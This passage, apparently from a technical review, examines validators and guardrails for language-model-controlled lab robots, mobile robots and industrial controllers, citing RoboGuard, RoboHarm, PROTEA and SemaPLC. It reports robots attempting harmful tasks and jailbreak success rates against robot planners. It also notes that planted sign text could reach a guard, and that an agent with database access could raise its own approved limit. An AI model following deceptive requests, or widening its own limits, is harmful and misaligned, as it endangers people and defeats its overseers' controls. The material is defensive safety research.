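| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
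| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler checks that the record is complete, that both substances are recognized and that code exists for this type of rule. It then selects a prewritten compatibility check and fills in the details. When the controller proposes to pour acid into a beaker, the guard looks up the beaker's contents and checks each pair of substances against a table of incompatible pairs. If the table lists the pair, the guard blocks the pour. Otherwise the robot proceeds, and the software updates its record of the beaker's contents for the next check.

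The compiler is right to reject a faulty translation of a safety rule, but this leaves the robot free to break the rule, whereas rejecting a faulty command keeps the robot still. Somebody should review the rejected rules before the first run and write guards for them by hand.

Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules: 71 from laboratory manuals, 62 hazard statements from the PubChem database, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. They reworded each rule in several ways to produce 812 annotated examples, and five people reviewed each example. These examples train a model to handle different phrasing, but they cover only the original 203 rules.

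Yang and colleagues trained the translator on three of the sources and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. It scored 79.4 out of 100 on F1 for identifying the actions that a rule covers, but its conditions matched the reference exactly only 23.1% of the time. The second figure probably understates the translator's accuracy, since they warn that their scoring can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. They argue that the right actions and substances are enough for many guards, because prewritten code supplies the rest. This is convincing for incompatible chemicals, where the condition is always much the same, but less so for temperature limits, because a guard with the wrong number may be useless.

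### Where the remaining unsafe events come from

Yang and colleagues tested the guards in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. They report unsafe events in 39.5% of runs with guards from the language model before any training on laboratory rules, and in 23.8% with the final system. Because both figures come from runs with guards, the drop shows the value of better translation rather than of the guards themselves. Guards built with simple text patterns gave 34.2%, so the untrained model did worse than a much simpler method. Results varied considerably between the four sources, with standard deviations of 8.9 points before training and 6.4 for the final system.

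The paper does not break down the remaining 23.8%, but a separate test on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, suggests two causes:

| Source of the guards | Unsafe scenarios caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 54 | 16 | 4 |
| LabGuard's translations | 41 | 29 | 7 |

Even guards built from the human annotations missed 16 scenarios, because LabGuard has no type of check for those hazards, such as the heat that a reaction gives off. Better translation would not catch these. The other 13 misses come from translation errors. The translated guards missed about a quarter of what the human-annotated guards caught, although Yang and colleagues describe them as approaching the limit that the human annotations set. The simulated runs may contain a different mix of hazards, so these proportions may not apply to the 23.8%.

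The count of unsafe events is also uncertain, because in the simulated runs the guard software logged them and may have missed hazards it had no check for. The team rescored the runs afterwards in only one test, a pouring task designed to go wrong. In that test, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter on the arm's movements alone cut them to 0.9, so limits on motion contributed more than rules about chemicals in that task.

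### What the validator has to know about each vessel

In a real laboratory, software has to keep a record of what every container holds, whereas a simulator already has this information. Suppose a robot disinfects its tubing with bleach in the morning and empties the bleach into a waste bottle. In the afternoon, a different protocol cleans a glass cell with hydrochloric acid and empties the acid into the same bottle, where it reacts with the bleach and releases toxic chlorine gas.

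| Command | Verdict on the command alone | Record of the bottle beforehand | Verdict with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty 40 mL of bleach into waste | Pass | Empty | Pass |
| Empty 20 mL of hydrochloric acid into waste | Pass | 40 mL of bleach | Block |

Reviewing the whole afternoon protocol would not help, because bleach does not appear in it. The safety filter at Duke likewise did not account for laser settings left by an earlier script. The bottle's record therefore has to be kept after the protocol ends, until someone empties the bottle.

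The record of a vessel's contents also has to list every substance, with amounts. If the robot rinses the tubing with water after adding bleach, a record of only the latest addition would list water and omit the bleach. When the robot moves a mixture, the record has to include every component in the new vessel's contents, so that a millilitre of diluted bleach still counts as bleach there. "Bleach", "NaClO" and "sodium hypochlorite" have to lead to the same entry. LabGuard uses text patterns to help identify substances, because a guard with an unrecognised name may not compile.

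*UniLabOS* (2025) describes an operating system for automated laboratories that simulates volumes before a liquid-handling run and lets an agent query the current state of the labware. Tracking volumes alone can detect an overflow or an empty well, but not an incompatible mixture.

A validator should treat a vessel with no record as unknown, not empty. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, includes a tracking system that the model can query by vessel number. In one example, a model found no record and no readable label for a bottle, so it declined to put the bottle in the fridge. That was the right decision, but it depended on the model's judgment. A validator could enforce the same caution by refusing any transfer into or out of an unidentified vessel.

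A complete record can still be wrong from the start. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) points out that liquid-handling robots rely on a user to confirm that everything is in its place, and that nothing checks whether the actual layout matches the expected one. If the user has put acid where the record lists water, every later entry repeats the mistake. The record also has to include anything people add by hand.

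Reactions cause a further problem, since the contents of a flask may no longer be what the robot put in. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement. A validator that relies on the record of what the robot added would need the same correction, because it cannot look up an unrecorded substance in a compatibility table.

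The table also simplifies the chemistry. LabGuard's lookup treats a pair of substances the same in either order, but chemists add concentrated sulfuric acid to water because adding water to the acid can make the liquid boil and spit. Concentration also matters, since a rule that forbids sulfuric acid and water together would block AutoLabs's fourth experiment, which uses a dilute solution of the acid as a catalyst. A useful rule for this pair needs to include the order, concentration and amount, and perhaps the rate of addition. Hazards that develop during a long wait also need rules about time, which engineers can write in temporal logic.

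### Refusals in a working laboratory

Figures from real equipment are rare, but Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, report every refusal in one campaign at the University of Toronto. Chemists prepared 28 small reactions, and an agent decided which to inject into an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. A researcher first approved limits on the method, the wells and the number of injections. The agent then made 465 tool calls, of which the checks refused or deferred 12:

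- Three repeated an identical call.
- Three requested a well that was already in the queue.
- Two tried to create a campaign that already existed.
- Two conflicted with another session on the instrument.
- One came before the researcher had enabled the agent.
- One found the instrument's queue full.

None of the 12 involved a chemical hazard, and Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The agent never tried to use an unapproved method and had no command that could mix reagents, so the campaign provides little evidence of how such checks would handle a dangerous protocol. It does show that routine checks are useful, for example in stopping an agent that keeps resubmitting the same request.

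The approved limits were less secure than the checks that enforced them. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 to measure every well. The interface had no way to change an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the database without a second approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change had no effect. But software that can write to that database could raise its own limit, so a laboratory should not give the agent that access.

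Two wells produced no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers. A log of commands would list both samples as injected. In a system that also mixes chemicals, a failed transfer would make the record wrong for two vessels, because the source would hold more than expected and the destination less. The software should then mark both vessels as unknown until someone has checked them.

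## Checking robot plans against the objects in the room

A liquid handler works on a deck where every plate has a fixed place, so software can keep a record of what each vessel holds. A robot in a kitchen, an office or an untidy laboratory often has no such record and must identify the objects around it from camera images. RoboHarm, a benchmark that the robot-testing company Robocurve published on September 18, 2026, recorded what three current models did when they had to rely on camera images and were given a dangerous instruction.

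### 300 trials with plain instructions

Robocurve gave each model five instructions, 20 times each, on a pair of robot arms that list at $2,999 apiece. The tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, put a power bank in a pot of water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are general-purpose models that received camera images and moved the arms through tool calls. MolmoAct2 is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into movement and has no way to refuse in words. Human reviewers judged every trial, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. The totals come from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*:

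| Model | Trials | Safety refusals | Attempts | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused all 20 trials of the doll task and attempted all 80 of its other trials. Astra refused the burner task once and the power bank task once. More trials ended because an arm overheated (25) than because a model refused on safety grounds (22).

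The completion figures mostly measure dexterity. Fable attempted all 20 chemical pours and finished 4, while Astra finished 10. A more capable model would presumably finish more. The doll instruction is the only one that names a violent act and the only one with a human-like target in the scene. Tom's Hardware points out that the test cannot show whether the wording or the target made Fable refuse.

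The instruction in RoboHarm's chemical task told the model to pour both containers into the same cup and didn't mention any danger. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a text filter looking for a phrase such as "mix bleach and ammonia" would have found little to flag. The motion is also the same as for two containers of water. The surviving documentation does not fully establish what the containers held, so RoboHarm shows how the models responded to the labels, not whether toxic gas formed. With five scenes and one wording for each task, it also can't give a general refusal rate, but it does show that a laboratory cannot count on the model's refusal in place of an external check.

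This may be partly because a model has to recognise a danger before it can refuse, so one that misreads a scene will send a bad command without seeing a reason to object. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the text versions, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these rates do not represent everyday use.

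### RoboGuard's rules and map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which was developed for a wheeled robot and checks plans outside the model that produces them. An engineer gives RoboGuard general rules in ordinary language. The three rules in the main experiments were to respect privacy, not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard works out what the rules forbid in the robot's current surroundings and checks each plan against those restrictions.

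The planner, a language model, writes plans using a small set of functions. For example, `goto` drives the robot to a region, and `inspect` drives it to an object and queries a vision model about that object. The robot uses its camera and laser scanner to build a map of objects, such as people, chairs and doors, and of regions it can drive to. A link between two regions marks a path, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

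A second language model receives the rules, the list of functions and the map. It works through the rules one at a time and writes constraints on the robot's actions, with a reason for each. It never receives the user's request, so a deceptive request to the planner cannot influence it directly. However, it does read the map, so text planted in the room could still reach it if a vision model copied the words on a sign into an object's description.

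LabGuard also uses a model to translate rules, but before the robot starts, when people can read the result. RoboGuard's constraints depend on where everyone is standing, so its model has to write new ones as the map changes, and people have little opportunity to review them.

### Temporal logic

The constraints are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. Ordinary logic can express that a robot enters a store room and inspects a freezer, but not which comes first. LTL adds the time operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). An exclamation mark means "not", and an arrow means "implies".

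- `G(!goto(store_1))` means that the robot never goes to the store room.
- `G(goto(exit_1) -> F(!goto(exit_1)))` means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it later does something else. A plan that ends with the robot parked in the exit breaks this constraint.
- `!goto(lab_1) U inspect(door_1)` means that the robot stays out of the laboratory until it inspects the door, which it has to do at some point.

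Ordinary code can turn such a formula into an automaton, here a finite-state machine that reads the plan one action at a time. For `G(!goto(aisle_1))`, the automaton needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept" and moves permanently to "broken" if it reads `goto(aisle_1)`. The plan satisfies the constraint if the automaton finishes in "kept".

### One plan checked by hand

Suppose a user asks a laboratory robot to check a freezer in the store room. Two aisles lead there from the hall, and the map shows a person in the first. From the rule against harming anyone, the second model writes `G(!goto(aisle_1))`, because the robot could hit the person. The planner, meanwhile, proposes three actions:

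| Action | State of the automaton afterwards |
|---|---|
| `goto(hall_1)` | Kept |
| `goto(aisle_1)` | Broken |
| `inspect(freezer_1)` | Broken |

The automaton finishes in "broken", so the plan fails before the robot moves.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the next stage as a repair that follows the proposed plan as closely as safety allows. The algorithm they print is cruder, returning the whole plan if it passes and only the safety constraints if it doesn't. The constraint in this example gives the robot no task, and the robot can satisfy it by staying where it is. For the robot to reach the freezer, the planner has to try again. The plan passes if the planner replaces `aisle_1` with `aisle_2`.

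The paper includes a proof that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed, but the proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are the right ones. It also applies only to the actions named in the plan, and this robot's `goto` function finds its own shortest route. If the planner leaves out the aisle and proposes just `goto(store_1)`, the automaton never reads `goto(aisle_1)` and the plan passes, even though the shortest route may run through the first aisle. The navigation software would probably steer around the person, but it would not avoid an aisle that is off limits for privacy, because nothing is physically in the way. The guard could catch such plans by expanding every `goto` into the regions along its route before checking them.

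### How well RoboGuard worked

The main experiments covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone. The team worded each one ten ways and tried every wording in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor environment, for 210 trials per attack method. The planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Without RoboGuard, plain requests produced harmful plans 1.3% of the time. Most of the plain requests stated an intention to hurt someone, so the low rate is consistent with Fable's refusal to stab the doll. Requests written to deceive the planner succeeded up to 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could revise their requests after seeing RoboGuard's verdicts succeeded 2.5% of the time, and those who could also read its map and constraints succeeded 5.2% of the time. The abstract's figure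 of "below 3%" doesn't cover this last group.

Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable constraints. In some trials, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate test in the office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with the normal guard and 12.8% when the second model wrote its constraints without first reasoning step by step. Also making that model's output more random raised the rate to 25.7%. The automaton was the same in all three cases, so the guard's effectiveness depended on how well the second model wrote the constraints.

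The team tried 35 harmful requests on the real robot. With deceptive wording, all of them succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. This is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 8%.

RoboGuard also allowed every safe task, but these were easy cases. The robot had to count chairs, look for a lost computer or inspect a plant, and no task in the main experiments required it to approach a person. In a supplementary test, the robot had to triage people after a disaster, but the rules for that test left out the one against harming people. It is therefore unclear how often the guard would block a safe task that involves approaching someone, such as handing them a parcel.

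### Typed commands and motion planning

Robot arms have long used a different kind of check, based on the shape and position of objects. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) combines this check with a bounded command interface in a kitchen robot at Imperial College London. The language model can act only through typed MCP calls, and a schema check rejects malformed ones. Ordinary code then finds the object in a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from a colour and depth camera, and generates candidate motions.

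The robot receives only candidate motions that pass two tests. The first checks whether any combination of joint angles puts the gripper where it needs to be. The second checks whether the arm would overlap with objects in the scene model at any point along its path.

In *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a vision-language model can help identify which object the user meant, but it can't override the geometric checks. The planner can also name an object to avoid, and the software then adds a safety margin around it and treats the enlarged shape as an obstacle. Objects get this margin only if the planner identifies them as needing it.

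Margins make geometric checks err on the side of caution. *Decompose and Reorganize* (2026) describes a check with a 3 cm margin. Of the 57 obstacle positions the check rejected, 17 would not have caused a collision. False alarms like these may delay the robot, but they don't cause collisions.

Geometric checks suit a validator because it doesn't need to identify an object to avoid it. The software can treat an unlabelled bottle as an obstacle, and it can treat space the camera cannot see as occupied. However, depth cameras often fail to detect clear glass, which is common in laboratories. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The software can also enforce these zones using position alone if it treats anything that might be a person as one.

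These checks would do little to stop the RoboHarm pour. The commands might be `pour(container_1, cup_1)` followed by `pour(container_2, cup_1)`. Both calls fit the schema, both containers are within reach, and the arm doesn't hit anything. The checks would also do little to stop a robot from setting a can on a burner or a power bank in a pot, because the planner has to permit contact where the object is meant to go. A larger margin around the bleach wouldn't help either, because the danger comes from what the bleach touches after it is poured.

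Other harms depend on whether someone relies on an object. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes tests in which models approved taking away a user's mobility aid. A motion planner treats a walking stick and a broom alike, as long thin objects that the gripper can lift. A check on a command to move one of them must identify which object it is and who depends on it.

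### Judging a step by the steps before it

In the chemical task, the first pour is harmless, but the second produces gas. *PROTEA* (2026) is a defence for cases where an attacker may have corrupted the planner. A separate language model judges the plan one action at a time, updates a stored description of the surroundings after each action, and decides whether the robot should continue. After the first pour, the description would list bleach in the cup, and the judge would use it to assess the second pour. The paper compares this method with two simpler ones that give the judge the whole plan at once, with either a full description of the surroundings or one filtered by object.

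LTL can express the same restriction without a judge. The formula `G(pour(bleach_1, cup_1) -> G(!pour(ammonia_1, cup_1)))` forbids pouring ammonia into the cup after bleach, and a matching formula covers the reverse order. But RoboGuard's published algorithm restarts the automaton for each plan, so it would miss bleach left by an earlier plan, as in the shared waste bottle. RoboGuard's maps list objects and their locations, but someone would have to add what each container holds.

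*PROTEA*'s stored description can keep this information from one step to the next, but a spill or a failed transfer would make it wrong. The judge is a language model, like AutoLabs's reviewer, so a laboratory could pair it with a table of incompatible chemicals that it cannot override. The judge could still block actions that the table allows.

Later work also has models judge individual actions. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and found generally high rates of harm. Its proposed safeguard uses a separate decision model and the visual context to review the task as a whole, each action, and each irreversible operation. The safeguard reduced harm for all six models and largely preserved their ability to complete tasks. Reviewing irreversible operations separately makes sense for pouring, because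 someone may have swapped the cup since the plan was approved. However, if the container is opaque, a camera can show only its label, which may not match the liquid inside.

### When the map is wrong

In the freezer example, if the camera misses the person in the first aisle, the second model receives a map with nobody on it and writes no constraint. The robot's original plan, straight down `aisle_1`, now passes. The automaton has worked correctly and the proof still holds, because the plan satisfies every existing constraint.

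*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, calls perception the first security boundary, and gives a missed pedestrian as an example of an error that changes which actions appear possible. Ravichandran and colleagues likewise list an accurate map as a requirement. Their simulated trials could not test it, because the guard received the simulated map as text, with no camera involved. The rate of 2.3% therefore excludes perception errors. Suppose a robot's camera misses one person in 20, and the model writes the right constraint for 98% of the people on the map. The robot then lacks the right constraint for about 7% of people, mostly because the camera missed them. Even a model that always wrote the right constraint would only reduce this to 5%.

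The real-robot experiments did include the camera, and one shows how the map affects what RoboGuard allows. A user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. At first the map contained nobody, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. The camera found a person early enough for the mapping software to add them to the map before the robot reached them, so RoboGuard wrote a constraint and blocked the approach.

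A validator can deal with an unlabelled bottle more easily than with a person who is missing from the map. The bottle is on the map, so the validator can reject any plan to pour from it, as it would for any vessel that has no record. A missing person has no map entry to trigger a rejection, so the validator would have to check when the robot last had a clear view of the aisle, and reject plans to enter if that was too long ago. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the robot from exploring a new building. A workable version might let the robot enter unseen areas slowly, with its obstacle sensors able to stop it whatever the map contains.

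A wrong label is hard to catch because the map of objects still looks complete. If someone has refilled a water bottle with ammonia, the vision system will still label it "water", and the guard will allow the robot to mix it with bleach. Rearranging the objects in a scene can also turn a safe action into a hazardous one, as in the cases *EnvTrap* (2026) examines. A barcode tied to the laboratory's inventory is better evidence of what a bottle contains than its appearance, as long as the inventory is up to date.

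## Setpoints and control programs for industrial plants

The tanks and pipes in a chemical plant stay in place, and engineers keep drawings of how they connect, so a validator can check a command against the drawings. A mobile robot has to build its map from camera images.

In industrial plants, language models either supply a value, such as a new setpoint, to a controller that is already running a program, or write the program itself. A validator can check a value against the plant's current condition. But a program may run for years, and a mistake in it can stay hidden until a sensor fails or a tank overfills, so the validator has to check it against situations that have not happened yet.

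### Writing values over OPC UA

In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) let an operator change a machine's settings by typing ordinary sentences instead of using its touch screen. They connected language models to a Siemens PLC over OPC UA, the industrial communication standard. The PLC publishes its variables as nodes, each with an identifier and a data type. One tool lets the model read a node, another lets it write a value, and a third adjusts a value by an amount or a percentage so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

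The team gave 50 commands to each of five models, all now old. GPT-5 mini carried out 49 correctly, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano 48 each, and two open-weight models 45 each. Nine of the 15 failures involved a wrong sign. For example, GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. A range check would normally pass that command, because both speeds would be within the allowed range. An operator who saw the old and new speeds before the new one was set would probably notice the error.

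In three failures, the model ran a tool twice. One model, asked to raise the speed by 20, raised it by 40. It also wrote to a text field twice, but this did no harm because the second write stored the same text. A laboratory or factory can reduce this risk by having the adjust tool calculate the new value once and send that, so a repeat changes nothing. In one of the 15 failures, the model asked for confirmation. This was scored as wrong, but it might have been the best response on a real machine.

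The system placed few limits on writes. Its prompt lists the four permitted variables, along with the machine's login details, but the list can't prevent the model from writing to other variables. Hofmann and colleagues describe no range limit, rate limit or approval step. The temperature is a 16-bit integer, which can hold any value from −32,768 to 32,767, so a type check would accept a setpoint of 30,000 °C. A plant could at least give the model a login that can write only to the four permitted variables.

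OPC UA also supports methods, which are named procedures on the server. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each factory module exposes its skills as methods, which an agent calls instead of setting raw variables. This is a bounded command interface, like `acquire_image` at the Advanced Photon Source. The agents completed their tasks in a simulated factory with six modules and also diagnosed hardware faults that produced no error message.

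### Checking a proposal against the plant's diagram

A piping and instrumentation diagram, or P&ID, is the standard drawing of a process plant. It gives every vessel, pump, valve and sensor a unique tag and records which pipes and signals connect them. Software can treat it as a graph, with equipment as points and pipes as links, and follow the links. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) includes a test question about which valves an operator would need to close to isolate a tank from everything upstream.

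*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses the diagram to check a model's proposals. The model works in a monitoring layer that can observe the plant but not act on it. It receives the plant's current state, recent measurements, the diagram and the operating procedures, all converted to text. A verification agent then checks each proposal, and an execution agent carries out the approved ones. Both agents are deterministic code.

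An invented example shows how the checks could work. A reactor gives off heat, and water flows through valve TV-101 into a jacket that cools it. The reactor is slightly too cold, so the model proposes closing TV-101 completely.

1. **Does the tag exist?** TV-101 is on the diagram. If the model had written TV-110 by mistake, the proposal would fail here.
2. **Can the controller move it?** TV-101 has a motorised or air-driven actuator. A temperature sensor or a hand-operated valve would fail this check.
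3. **Does the proposal agree with the valve's fail state?** The fail state is the position a valve takes when it loses power or compressed air. TV-101 springs open, so that the reactor keeps its cooling. A proposal that relied on the valve staying shut during a loss of air would contradict the diagram.
4. **What is downstream?** The code follows the pipe from TV-101 to the jacket and finds that the reactor would lose all its cooling.

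The diagram does not show whether that loss matters, so the validator also needs a rule, such as never shutting off the cooling while the reactor is in use. Schall supplies a list of forbidden actions for each scenario. If the list includes this rule, the verification agent blocks the proposal before it reaches the execution agent.

Suppose the model instead proposes reducing TV-101 from 60% open to 20%. The tag, actuator and fail state are the same, and the valve stays partly open, so the rule does not apply. But 20% may provide far too little cooling if the reaction is running fast, and the drawings don't show how much heat it is releasing. The checks also miss plant changes missing from the drawings, such as a temporary bypass pipe.

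Schall tested the system on five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993. In 43 proposals written for the test, the validator caught every fault in the categories it covers. A language model generated the proposals in another 50 runs. It proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the validator again caught every invalid proposal in those categories.

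The second result is good evidence that the model should not act alone. The perfect score is less informative because it covers only structural errors and actions already on the forbidden list. Code that looks up a tag will always detect a missing one, so this part of the test mainly confirms that the code works. The score also counts only bad proposals that the validator missed, so a validator that rejected every proposal would get the same score.

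### When refusing a command has a cost

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, measured what happens to the plant after a validator's decision. Their simulated plant has a reactor and a distillation column, and the agent must respond to faults such as a failed pump. Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios. They compared five arrangements: no validation beyond checking that a command can run, a language model as judge, a simulation of the proposed action, fixed rules alone, and fixed rules with a forecast of the consequences.

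With three of the four models tested, the validated arrangements reduced shutdowns to between 5 and 8. The choice of validator mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 shutdowns without validation, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a language model as judge. The difference between 13 and 15 could be due to chance in so few scenarios, but the judge did not reduce shutdowns.

Refusing a command is usually harmless at an accelerator, where the magnet keeps its present current, but refusing one at a plant that is already overheating leaves it overheating. A validator with overly strict rules can therefore cause a shutdown by blocking the action that would have prevented it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) provides a safe fallback for when no proposal passes. A fallback is sometimes the best available outcome. In four of the *OperAItor* scenarios, where the condenser loses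 its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant running.

The simulation used to check proposals had the same equations as the simulated plant, so its forecasts were more accurate than they would be for a real plant. A real plant's heat exchangers foul and its valves wear, so a simulation of it gradually becomes less accurate.

### Range limits and rate limits

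A range limit restricts the values a setpoint can take, and a rate limit restricts how quickly it can change. Rate limits matter because some equipment can withstand a given temperature but not a sudden change to it.

A hypothetical furnace has a permitted range of 20 to 900 °C and a ceramic lining that may crack if it heats faster than 5 °C per minute. The furnace is at 100 °C when a model sends a setpoint of 800 °C. The setpoint passes a range check and the heater runs at full power, although the 700 °C rise should take at least 140 minutes to protect the lining.

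A step limit like Osprey's helps but does not solve the problem, because it does not restrict how often the model can send commands. If each command may raise the setpoint by at most 50 °C, the model needs 14 commands to reach 800 °C. If it sends one every 10 seconds, it sends the last one 130 seconds after the first.

The limit on heating rate is safer in the PLC than in the validator. The PLC accepts 800 °C as the final target and raises a separate working setpoint by 5 °C per minute, or about 0.008 °C per cycle at ten cycles per second. This works however often the model sends commands, and also when the model goes offline. A validator that measured the time since the last command and allowed 5 °C for each minute would permit a single jump of 600 °C after two idle hours.

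The working setpoint can still differ from the furnace's actual temperature. If someone opens the door and the furnace cools from 400 °C to 300 °C, the working setpoint stays at 400 °C and the heater reheats the furnace as fast as it can. The PLC therefore needs to compare the measured temperature with the working setpoint and restart the ramp from the measured value when the gap is too large. It also needs a separate command, with no rate limit, to turn the heater off without waiting for a ramp in an emergency.

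### How to check a control program

A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and updates its outputs. The safety filter at Duke could not guarantee anything about scripts whose operations depend on measurements. Almost everything a PLC program does depends on measurements, so one simulated run is not enough to validate it.

Engineers have three main ways to check a control program. Compilation translates the program into a form the controller can run and finds misspelled names, wrong types and calls that don't fit the rest of the project. It can still accept a program that never sets one of its outputs. Simulation or testing runs the program with chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Model checking searches every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it returns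 the sequence of inputs that leads to that state.

Suppose the requirement is that a pump never runs while its inlet valve is closed, since many pumps overheat without liquid. A model writes this program in Structured Text, a common PLC language:

```
IF start AND valve_open THEN pump := TRUE; END_IF;
IF stop THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The program compiles. It also passes the obvious test, which is to close the valve, press start and confirm that the pump stays off. In the temporal logic that RoboGuard uses, the property is:

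`G(end_of_cycle -> !(pump & !valve_open))`

The property requires that, at the end of every cycle, the pump is not on with the valve closed. It applies at the end of the cycle because the PLC updates its outputs only then, so a value that `pump` holds briefly mid-cycle never reaches the motor.

The program has three inputs and remembers whether the pump was on, which gives 16 combinations to check. Two of them break the property. In both, the pump is already running, the valve closes and nobody presses stop. The first line does nothing because it only turns the pump on, and the second does nothing because it only responds to `stop`. Tests that always begin with the pump off would never find this. The repair is to change the second line:

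`IF stop OR NOT valve_open THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;`

The last line now turns the pump off in every cycle when the valve is closed, so the property holds in all 16 combinations. It therefore holds for any sequence of inputs, however long. Ordinary testing could not establish this for a large program.

### What the pump proof leaves out

The proof is about the variable `valve_open`, which comes from a switch on the valve. If the switch sticks in the open position, the program will run the pump with the valve closed, and the proof will still be correct. The valve can also close just after the PLC has read its inputs. The pump then stays on until the next cycle, and takes a little longer to stop turning after it is switched off.

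The specification is also incomplete. It does not require liquid in the tank, an open valve on the outlet side, or even that the pump ever run. A program consisting only of `pump := FALSE;` satisfies the property, so the engineer needs a second property requiring the pump to run when someone presses start with the valve open and the stop button released. If the valve's switch flickers while someone holds down the start button, the repaired program will turn the motor on and off repeatedly, which can damage it. Preventing that requires a timer that enforces a minimum time between starts.

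The proof covers only these two lines. If another part of the project sets `pump` to true later in the same cycle, the motor will run with the valve closed. The check has to include everything that can write to that output.

Larger programs also take much longer to check. Two 16-bit sensor readings have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, not counting the values the program stores. Model checkers group many states together instead of checking each one, but they still run out of time or memory on some programs.

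### Agents4PLC and the first automated checks

*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to put a model checker in a loop with language models. One agent writes the program, and others compile it and check it against formal properties. If a check fails, the error goes back for another attempt.

The 23 test programs generated with GPT-4o, now long out of date, all compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy programs and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed the model checker. A compile check alone would have accepted the other 13 as well. *AutoPLC* (2024) later reported a 78% pass rate on the same 23 tasks, although its team could not reproduce the Agents4PLC results.

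A language model also turned the written requirements into the formal properties. This creates a risk of shared mistakes like the one with AutoLabs's reviewer. If the model reads "inlet valve" as "outlet valve" in both the program and the property, the program will pass the model checker even though it operates the wrong valve.

### SemaPLC and the question of when a program is finished

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, built an agent that writes control programs to fit into an existing project. The team comes mainly from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The agent first looks up the project's variables and function blocks, then writes the code. It reviews the code against a checklist, compiles it with the rest of the project, and runs a test copy with forced inputs.

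In SemaPLC, the agent cannot declare its own work finished. Ordinary code compares every reported pass with the log of tool calls and rejects the pass if the log doesn't contain the test. Any edit to the program, even one that looks trivial, cancels all earlier results. If a check still fails after two repair attempts, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete.

SemaPLC catches mistakes that compilation misses. In one refinery task, a controller should use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow transmitter is faulty, with the fault taking priority. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used 2500 in both cases. A test that forced a low flow revealed the mistake, and the agent corrected the program. A range check would have missed it because both values are legitimate setpoints. The Agents4PLC program had a different mistake, which appears only when the flow is low and the transmitter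 is faulty at the same time, so a good test plan has to include combinations of conditions.

Tu and colleagues compared SemaPLC with three earlier systems, using seven language models for each:

| Measure (mean of seven models) | SemaPLC | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Single programs that pass the model checker (117 tasks) | 72.6% | 63.9% (Agents4PLC) |
| Programs that compile within a project (65 tasks) | 89.4% | 81.5% (AutoPLC) |
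| Output match with a reference program (same 65 tasks, out of 100) | 52.2 | 31.4 (AutoPLC) |

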